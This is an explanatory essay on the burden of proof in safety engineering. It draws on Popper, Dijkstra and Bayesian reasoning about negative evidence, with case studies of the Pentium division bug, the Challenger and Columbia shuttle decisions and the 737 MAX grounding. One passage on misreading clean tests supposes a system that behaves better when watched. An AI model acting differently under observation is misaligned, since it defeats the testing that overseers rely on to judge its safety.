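# Burden of proof in safety engineering: proving a system safe versus showing how it fails

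## Safety claims, counterexamples and the burden of proof

In safety engineering, the burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence on whether a system is safe enough to build, release or keep in use. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. Some laws require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, while others allow sales until somebody shows that the product does harm. The same choice comes up for aircraft, software, medicines, driverless cars and, more recently, AI systems. It is hard partly because a critic needs only one failure to show that a system is unsafe, while a designer who wants to show that it is safe has to deal with every way it could fail, including ways nobody has thought of.

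Intel's Pentium processor is a small example with unusually clear facts. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his computer gave the wrong answer when it divided 1 by 824,633,702,441. Three Pentium machines gave the same wrong answer, but his older computers did not. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry, Intel had already found the fault in its tests that May, judged it trivial and quietly corrected the design. The chip looked up each step of a division in a table, and five needed entries were missing. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who convinced one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. Newspapers and talk shows covered the story, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and on December 19 Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

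A single incorrect division refuted the claim that the chip divides correctly. People then argued for weeks about who had to prove what.

### One counterexample, many ways to fail

"This chip divides every pair of numbers correctly" is a universal statement, a statement about all the members of a class. Many safety claims have this form. A safety claim says that a system will not cause a named harm, or will do so no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions of use, and its strictest version is "no input makes this system cause harm". The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the logic of such statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains, no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. In engineering, a counterexample is an actual or demonstrated failure that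 falls within the scope of a safety claim and contradicts it. (Claims about rates are more forgiving, since one failure need not refute "fewer than one in a million".)

The critic claims the opposite, that some input makes this system cause harm. The critic can prove this by producing the input, but the designer cannot refute it by looking in a few places and finding nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns, since failing to see one here does not establish that there are none somewhere else. A designer who is told that there must be a flaw somewhere can therefore fairly complain that no finite search could disprove it.

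Exhaustive testing quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible inputs grows. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-digit binary numbers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. This maxim is slightly too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a program with a small, finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, which amounts to a proof. For anything larger, Dijkstra advised reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box.

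Finding a flaw reveals much more about a system's safety than removing it does. Suppose a system has five possible flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of existing. The chance that it has none is 0.9^5, or 59%. If an engineer rules out one of the five for certain, that chance rises to 0.9^4, or 66%. Dijkstra wrote the general formula as P = p^N, where P is the chance that the whole program is correct, p is the chance that one component is correct and N is the number of components. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

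Assuming that the flaws are independent is generous, because flaws often share a cause, such as a careless team. If the team is equally likely to have been careful or careless, and each of the five flaws has a 2% chance of existing under a careful team and an 18% chance under a careless one, then each flaw still has a 10% chance overall, and the system has a 64% chance of having none. If an inspector then checks for the first flaw and finds it, the probability that the team was careless rises to 90%. Even after a perfect repair, the system has only a 50% chance of being free of all five flaws, down from 64% before the inspection.

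In 1997, another flaw came to light in the Pentium family of chips. One short instruction could freeze the processor until someone restarted the computer, and correcting the division table had not fixed this.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

A counterexample can only count against a claim that has a stated scope. Popper insisted that scientists agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an online essay about machine learning, applies much the same idea to engineering. A metal rod might be rated for a certain load, over a certain time, within a certain temperature range. An engineer can test it under those conditions, and it can fail. According to the essay, checking whether a language model is safe is "meaningless" if nobody has said what it must not do or where people must not use it.

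Several readers objected. One wrote that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a written standard, so a serious but unsuccessful attempt to make a model do something dangerous is at least some evidence of safety. Both objections seem right. The essay's author accepted the distinction between what is true of a system and what anyone knows about it, and proposed the narrower thesis that nobody can claim a system is safe in a particular way without an idea of what being unsafe in that way would be. This thesis is consistent with both objections, and it is enough here because the burden of proof applies to claims.

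Stating the scope of a safety claim is of little use if the defender can change it afterwards. Popper complained that Marxists had rescued their theory from failed predictions by adding ad hoc assumptions. Engineers do the same if, after an accident, they change "the system is safe" to "the system is safe if people use it properly" and define proper use to exclude whatever the victim was doing. If they revise the claim this way after every accident, no accident can disprove it, and buyers can't learn anything from it.

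Intel's defence of the Pentium came close to this. Under the standard that most computers followed, the result of a division should be accurate to the last digit the chip stores. After Nicely's discovery, Intel published a paper estimating that an average user would meet an error once every 27,000 years. This was a new claim, about the rate of errors, which depends heavily on which numbers the user divides. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) put the rate at one error in every 9 billion divisions of random numbers at double precision, the usual format for scientific work. But when he used whole numbers below 100 reduced by a millionth, which are not unusual data, one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

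A defender can honestly retreat to a narrower claim if they admit that the old one has failed and the system's use is restricted to match. A bridge whose rating drops from 40 tonnes to 20 can be safe again if somebody turns the heavy lorries away. Defenders may also question the counterexample. Popper accepted that an apparent refutation may come from a faulty measurement, and he compared the decision to accept a refutation to a jury's verdict, which follows rules but can still be mistaken. In 1994, the results from Nicely's older computers made it hard to dismiss his counterexample as a fault in his program.

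### When a failed search is evidence of safety

A clean test can be evidence of safety, even though testing can never prove that flaws are absent. Since John Locke, textbooks have listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples like "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares this with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. People routinely accept arguments of the second kind, and they are often right to. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the search was to find side effects if the drug had them.

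Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability that a flaw exists before the test, and let s be the probability that the test catches the flaw if it is there. Assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. Then

P(flaw, given a clean test) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If twenty of a hundred systems have the flaw, a test that catches it half the time will expose ten of them. The other ten will be among the ninety systems that pass, so a system that passes still has an 11% chance of having the flaw. A test that catches the flaw 95% of the time will expose nineteen, leaving one flawed system among the 81 that pass, or about 1%. If the test cannot catch the flaw, every system passes and the probability stays at 20%. Treating a pass as evidence of safety is a fallacy only in this last case.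 In the other two it is an ordinary inductive argument, which is stronger when the test catches the flaw more often. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) also conclude, in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, that the textbook examples of such arguments are weak rather than unsound.

People seem to judge an argument more by the reliability of its source than by whether it is for or against a proposition. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. The averages for arguments for and against the proposition were much closer, at 4.53 and 4.27.

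In practice, engineers have to estimate s. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Two ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given all the places where searches had failed. They describe the work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They capped the sensors' chance of detecting a working beacon at 0.9, because manufacturers' figures tend to be optimistic, and gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one within range. If the beacons survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72.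 The analysts leaned towards the second possibility and settled on 0.77. With that figure, hearing nothing would reduce a 20% chance that the wreck lay in some searched area to about 5%.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, but they would have heard nothing whether the beacons had failed or the wreck was elsewhere. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that neither had worked, and the wreck was found in a high-probability part of that map. Investigators later connected the one beacon they had recovered to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues wrote that, with hindsight, they should have considered the failure of the beacons and the position of the wreck jointly.

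Tests can also miss a flaw because of their designers' assumptions. Pratt observed that engineers who believe that part of a table is unreachable will not write a test that reaches it. Their tests cannot find a flaw in that part, however many times they are run. He thought that randomly generated tests had a better chance, because they do not depend on the designer's beliefs. Lists of known hazards raise a related problem because they are seldom complete. If a railway timetable does not mention Hatfield, a traveller can safely infer that the train does not stop there, because timetables are complete. Engineers cannot safely rule out a hazard just because a list omits it.

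Critics can also misuse a lack of observed failures. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, was testifying at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans when a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* examines his reasoning with Bayes' rule. If the lack of sabotage made a secret plot more likely, an act of sabotage would have had to make one less likely, and it is hard to believe that Warren would have accepted that. A critic can reasonably say that a clean test was too weak to change the probability of a flaw much. But to say that passing the test makes danger *more* likely, the critic has to hold that dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones. That could be true of a system that behaves better when watched,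 but the critic would need to argue for it separately.

The lack of a good argument that a system is dangerous can also be some evidence that it is safe. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a hypothesis counts against it. It again matters whether anyone competent has looked for such an argument.

### Burden, standard and default

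Even when everyone has done the calculations correctly, the answer may still be uncertain, and someone has to decide anyway. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) separates two conclusions that a court can draw when evidence is missing. One is about what is plausibly true. The other is about what the court should *take* as true, and it comes from a legal presumption, regardless of what anyone believes.

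Decisions about safety need similar rules, with three separate parts. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how strong it must be. The default is what happens if neither side proves its point, such as launching or not launching. In November 1994, customers who wanted a Pentium replaced had the burden of proof, the standard was whatever satisfied an Intel engineer, and the default was that they kept the faulty chip. In December, although the facts about the chip had not changed, Intel dropped the requirement and offered a replacement to anyone who asked.

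The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that one position stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. The philosophical paper *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* distinguishes between having to *possess* adequate evidence and having to *provide* it to others. The duty to provide evidence can move back and forth, so a manufacturer that has met the standard need not provide more until a critic raises something new. But the manufacturer must possess adequate evidence for as long as it believes the product is safe. In safety engineering, the manufacturer usually provides its evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A critic can attack one step of this argument with a reason for doubt, which engineers call a defeater, without having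 to point to an accident.

Both ways of placing the burden of proof have drawbacks. If designers must prove safety, useful systems will go unused whenever proof is expensive or impossible, and the people who would have benefited rarely know it. If critics must produce a concrete failure, the first convincing evidence may be a disaster. Critics also need access to the system, and Nicely could refute Intel because he had a Pentium to test.

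### How small a risk is small enough

The standard of proof should depend on what is at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". A strict standard protects one side from mistakes and exposes the other to more of them. The use of decision theory to model such standards began with papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Probabilism*. Doctors face a similar problem when they must treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that they should weigh the probability of the disease, the benefit of treating people who have it and the drawbacks of treating people who do not.

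For a dangerous system the calculation is short. Let B be the benefit of going ahead if all goes well, L the loss if disaster follows, and p the probability of disaster, with both B and L measured against not going ahead. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL, and the expected value of holding back is zero. Going ahead is therefore worthwhile when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and so the condition is

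p < B / (B + L)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, even a 49% chance of disaster is acceptable. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the probability of disaster must be below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the earlier system has a 20% chance of a flaw that would certainly lead to disaster. Even if the system passes the test that catches the flaw 95% of the time, the risk is still about twelve times too high. The test would have to catch the flaw at least 99.6% of the time to bring the risk below the limit.

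The formula replaces an impossible demand for certainty with a number that some designers can meet, but it doesn't specify who must establish that number. If one honest expert puts p at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the formula supports launching under the first estimate and stopping under the second, so the decision depends on which is the default.

It also assumes that the designer must go ahead now or never. Suppose again that L is 999 times B, and that p is 1 in 2,000, well under the threshold. Going ahead today has an expected value of half of B. Now suppose that a further test would catch nine out of ten of the flaws that lead to disaster, and that the designer would cancel if it found one. Waiting for the result raises the expected value to about 95% of B. So even though the risk is below the threshold, it is better to wait unless the delay would lose more than 45% of B.

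The formula also leaves out who gets B and who suffers L. A company that collects the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the loss can use the same formula to justify a risk of about 1 in 100, ten times what is acceptable for everyone taken together. An official who will take the blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the benefit will insist on a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000. The company and the official could therefore disagree about whether to switch the system on even if they agreed on every fact about it.

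## Decisions to fly: Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the evening of January 27, 1986, more than thirty engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a telephone conference about whether the space shuttle *Challenger* should launch the next morning. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, first advised NASA, the US space agency, not to launch. By about 11 p.m. it had reversed its advice, although nobody had made a new measurement. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate. The testimony in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows, almost step by step, how the burden of proof moved from one side to the other.

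### What the engineers knew about cold

Thiokol made each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it. When the booster ignites, the rising pressure opens a gap in the joint, and a ring has to fill the gap before hot gas gets through. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the commission that bench tests had shown a ring keeping contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds and being less likely to do so after that. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the surrounding grease, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A cold ring therefore moves more slowly and may not fill the gap in those first milliseconds.

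The coldest previous launch was flight 51-C in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards and found that hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. In *Telecon Meeting*, an account of the teleconference, Boisjoly recalls that this inspection was behind the effort to stop the *Challenger* launch. The forecast for January 28, 1986 implied a joint temperature of about 31°F (−1°C), 22°F colder than on any previous flight.

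Since December 1982, NASA had classed the joint's seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after engineers found erosion on a secondary ring, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials with final authority over Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

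### The teleconference

Thiokol's engineers first raised concerns about the cold with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, and suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

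On the main call, which began at 8:45 p.m., the engineers went through charts they had just faxed, some of them handwritten. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he had no figures and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else pointed out that flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F, had also had soot behind a primary ring. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

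Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. NASA's launch rules set no minimum temperature for the joints, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said NASA should not launch if Thiokol opposed it.

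The managers had some evidence for their position. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed at the rate of pressurisation found in a real motor. Thiokol had also cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of O-rings, and they still sealed. In a NASA tally of 171 field joints (the joints that workers assemble at the launch site), six had an eroded primary ring, but all six rings had sealed. Thiokol's limit of 53°F was just the coldest temperature at which anyone had flown. NASA officials told the commission that the company's data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and this was a reasonable criticism of the 53°F limit. But the tests at 30°F had used a laboratory rig, without the joint or the putty that protected it. The coldest test of a complete motor that Mulloy could cite had been at 40°F.

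At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs of the blackened grease, until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

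During the break Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had argued that a launch at 31°F was outside the motor's limits, whether or not anyone could show that the seals would fail. As he understood it, the motor had to be qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because the propellant insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would hardly change its average temperature, whatever the cold did to the seals.

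Neither Mulloy nor Reinartz told the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if those officials had had Thiokol's information.

### Proving that it would fail

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol's engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to prove that it was safe. Lund's similar testimony is more striking because Lund had changed sides. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, and that Lund did not realise until several days later that the roles had switched that evening. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said. McDonald testified that NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature alone made the problem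 more serious.

The managers remembered it differently. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought the questioning was typical of readiness discussions, and Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers had been looking for a proof that did not exist. *Challenger*'s boosters had six field joints, and five of them did not fail, so anyone who had "proved" the night before that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about those five. The engineers were claiming that the risk was too high, and a launch can be far too risky and still probably succeed. Most dangerous launches are not certain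 to fail, so a demand for proof of failure misses them.

The next morning, Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle's orbiter, ran into the same difficulty. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell could not predict where it would go when the engines lit. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would not reach the orbiter. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, told the meeting that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. If the contractor has to prove safety, those words mean "do not launch", but Arnold Aldrich, the NASA manager in charge of the meeting, took them as a reservation and went ahead. The commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also wrote that NASA seemed to be requiring proof that the launch was unsafe, rather than proof that it was safe. The ice did not contribute to the accident.

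### What the O-ring record implied

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what would have counted as proof that the Challenger launch was unsafe. They answered that it had to be a probability, because the damage varied by chance from flight to flight. Their introduction is reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout. They used only data that existed on the night before the launch. There had been 24 flights, and NASA could recover and inspect the boosters from 23 of them.

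The people on the teleconference had compared only the flights on which O-rings in the field joints were damaged. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no clear trend. The sixteen undamaged flights seemed to contain no information about temperature, so nobody considered them. With all 23 flights included, the pattern is hard to miss. Four flights had launched below 65°F, and all four had damage. Of the nineteen warmer ones, only three did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. (That is a little flattering, since it draws the line at 65°F after looking at the data.)

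It is less clear that Thiokol's engineers deserve the blame for missing this. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, later called their charts scandalously inadequate. As Vice's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made* recounts, Boisjoly and the ethicist Wade Robison replied in 2002 that the same engineers had been warning about the O-rings for months. Boisjoly had also been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back. The engineers had one afternoon to assemble their case and did not control the budget for the tests that would have strengthened it.

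To estimate the risk at 31°F, Dalal and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for relating the probability of an event to some other quantity. If *p* is the probability that hot gas erodes the primary ring in a given joint, and *t* is the temperature, the model is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*

*a* and *b* are the values that make the observed pattern of damage most probable. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published in 1988 by the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, gives a worked example of the same kind. At the pressure that technicians used to check *Challenger*'s joints for leaks, *a* is 8.3 and *b* is −0.17, so the probability of erosion in each joint is about 13% at 60°F and 95% at 31°F.

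Erosion destroys a shuttle only if gas also blows past the eroded ring, the gas starts to erode the secondary ring, and the secondary ring then fails. The first step had happened in 7 of 24 cases, and the second in 2 of those 7. Multiplying 0.95 by these two fractions gives each joint about an 8% chance of secondary-ring erosion. The committee had no data on the third step, because no secondary ring had failed in flight. If the secondary ring fails one time in four, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is about 11%. If it always fails, the chance is 39%. The committee offered this calculation only as an illustration, and its 90% interval under the one-in-four assumption ran from 1% to 12%.

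Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so the delay Thiokol had asked for would have removed most of the risk. Launching in the cold made sense only if the harm from waiting for a warmer day exceeded about a tenth of the combined value of the mission, the shuttle and the crew. Even the delay until April that Mulloy worried about would have done far less harm than that, and Florida is seldom below 53°F for long.

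The weak point in the analysis is the extrapolation. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression is unsuited to predictions so far below the data's lowest temperature, 53°F, and that experts' judgement has to make up for the missing data. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, measured how much the choice of model matters by comparing six models, including one in which temperature had no effect. He initially treated them as equally likely. After taking the data into account, he gave the no-effect model a probability of 0.5%. The others all fitted the past flights well but disagreed about 31°F, so the plausible range for the probability of erosion widened from 50–100% to 33–100%. Draper points out that this uncertainty strengthens the case against launching, because more of the range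 lies above any risk that NASA could have accepted. It would, however, seriously handicap someone who had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

NASA's managers and working engineers disagreed about how safe the shuttle was, even in good weather. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

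The engineers' figure was close to estimates based on past rocket flights. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it ought to be.

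Twenty-four successful launches could not settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The record was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely at the managers' rate as at the higher one. The damage to the O-rings was much more informative, but the managers misread it. Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend it to crack. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68 flights. At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

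### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. On January 16, about 82 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell what damage the foam had done. They ran a computer model calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller, and they wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. Spaceflight Now reproduces the official count of three requests for images, all unsuccessful, and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found no one, and ended the effort.

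The engineers had to show that the foam had put the shuttle in danger before they could get the photographs, but they needed the photographs to show it. Two days later a manager, Don McCormack, summarised their analysis for Ham's team. In the transcript that Vice quotes, McCormack mentioned that the heat shield could have lost a whole tile, and Ham asked whether this "would be a turnaround issue only", meaning something to repair before the next flight. McCormack agreed. On February 1 hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. In a test that summer, investigators fired a block of foam at a section of wing, and the foam punched a hole through it.

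The official inquiry's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) compares the two accidents at length. Board member Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had also served on the Rogers Commission, heard "echoes" of *Challenger*. The board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. It also suggested that managers should have asked for proof that *Columbia* had not been harmed.

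The mistake seems worse here than in 1986. Calling off a launch is disruptive, but photographing a wing takes little effort, so requesting photographs should require much less evidence than stopping a mission. Some managers believed that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle, which would have made the photographs useless. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether the shuttle *Atlantis*, which was being prepared for a March launch, could have reached the crew in time. It concluded that a rescue would have been risky but feasible.

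### Was it really the burden of proof?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the *Challenger* decision and came to think that the usual story gives too much weight to the evening before the launch. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes what she calls the normalization of deviance. Engineers find that a part is not behaving as its designers intended, analyse the deviation, decide that the risk is acceptable and fly again. When the flight succeeds, everyone comes to expect the deviation, and it becomes a precedent for accepting a slightly larger one. NASA first found eroded O-rings in 1981. Over the following years, engineers as well as managers at Thiokol and Marshall followed the official procedures and repeatedly agreed that the joint was safe to fly.

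In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers ran the teleconference as they always did, questioning contractors hard and expecting numbers. Thiokol's engineers had got through this questioning before by arguing that the erosion was tolerable. This time they had to argue nearly the opposite from much the same data, and their argument was weak by Marshall's usual standards. Vaughan found no evidence that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule.

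Much of the record supports this. On January 9 Thiokol had certified in writing that the *Challenger* boosters were ready to fly, without mentioning the O-rings. The burden of proof was on the contractor, as it was supposed to be, and a signed certification was enough to meet it. The Rogers Commission's chapter on the joint's history describes how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Feynman saw the same drift in the main engines. The original rule allowed an engine part to fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA let them run for 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had first found a crack, and later stopped counting a crack as a failure. Similarly, NASA's design requirements did not allow *Columbia*'s tank to shed foam, but the CAIB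 shows that by 2003 managers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They had kept flying after a large piece came off a few months earlier, partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

Still, Vaughan's account does not explain away the testimony. Boisjoly and Lund at Thiokol, who ended up on opposite sides, both said that the requirement had reversed that evening, and Rockwell's John Peller said much the same about the ice. All three were speaking after the disaster, when such a memory would be convenient, especially for Lund. But the reversal would have happened even if Marshall's managers had demanded equally hard numbers for every claim. Nobody had hard numbers for 31°F, so the default decision stood. By January 27 the default was to launch, because the readiness review twelve days earlier had approved the boosters. That approval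 was the result of years of accepting damage.

Vaughan's account explains why the shuttle was dangerous better than the reversed burden of proof does, but the reversed burden is the better explanation of why NASA launched on January 28. If Marshall had required proof on January 27 that the boosters were safe at 31°F, Thiokol could not have supplied it, and the seven astronauts would have lived. But *Challenger* would have flown on a warmer day with the same defective joint. At the 2% risk per launch that Dalal and colleagues estimated for 60°F, NASA would have had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. If NASA had instead treated the first eroded O-ring in 1981 as a design failure, it would have had to redesign the joint, and there would have been no teleconference.

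The two also call for different remedies. A rule that the contractor must always prove safety would have stopped the launch in the cold, but would not have kept the standard of proof from gradually loosening. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety offices. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006), in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, note that these changes had led people to expect fewer accidents. The changes did not prevent managers from getting used to falling foam.

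### Three days in March 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer test of the default because several regulators faced the same decision at the same time. On October 29, 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after takeoff, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

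In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed the software, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. This assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, in a cockpit full of alarms. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, when a House committee released it. The FAA's decision was less reckless than the figure suggests, because the 15 crashes were spread over decades and thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. The FAA expected a repair within months, and with only a few hundred aircraft in service, another crash before then was unlikely. But the estimate relied heavily on an assumption about how pilots would behave, which nobody had tested properly.

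On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Investigators had not yet read the flight recorders, but two nearly new aircraft of the same model had now crashed shortly after takeoff within five months, and public tracking data suggested that both had climbed and descended erratically.

China grounded the MAX on March 11, citing the similarities between the accidents and a policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards. Indonesia did the same that day. The FAA responded to the talk of similarities by saying that it had not received data that would let it draw conclusions or take action. On March 12 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority closed its airspace to the MAX as a precaution, saying that it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The European Union's regulator suspended flights later the same day because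 it could not exclude a common cause. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the evidence had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no other regulator had supplied evidence for doing so.

After the second crash, the British regulator stopped MAX flights because it lacked evidence that the aircraft was safe, while the American regulator let them continue because it lacked evidence that the aircraft was unsafe. Neither made a logical error, since each required evidence for a different claim.

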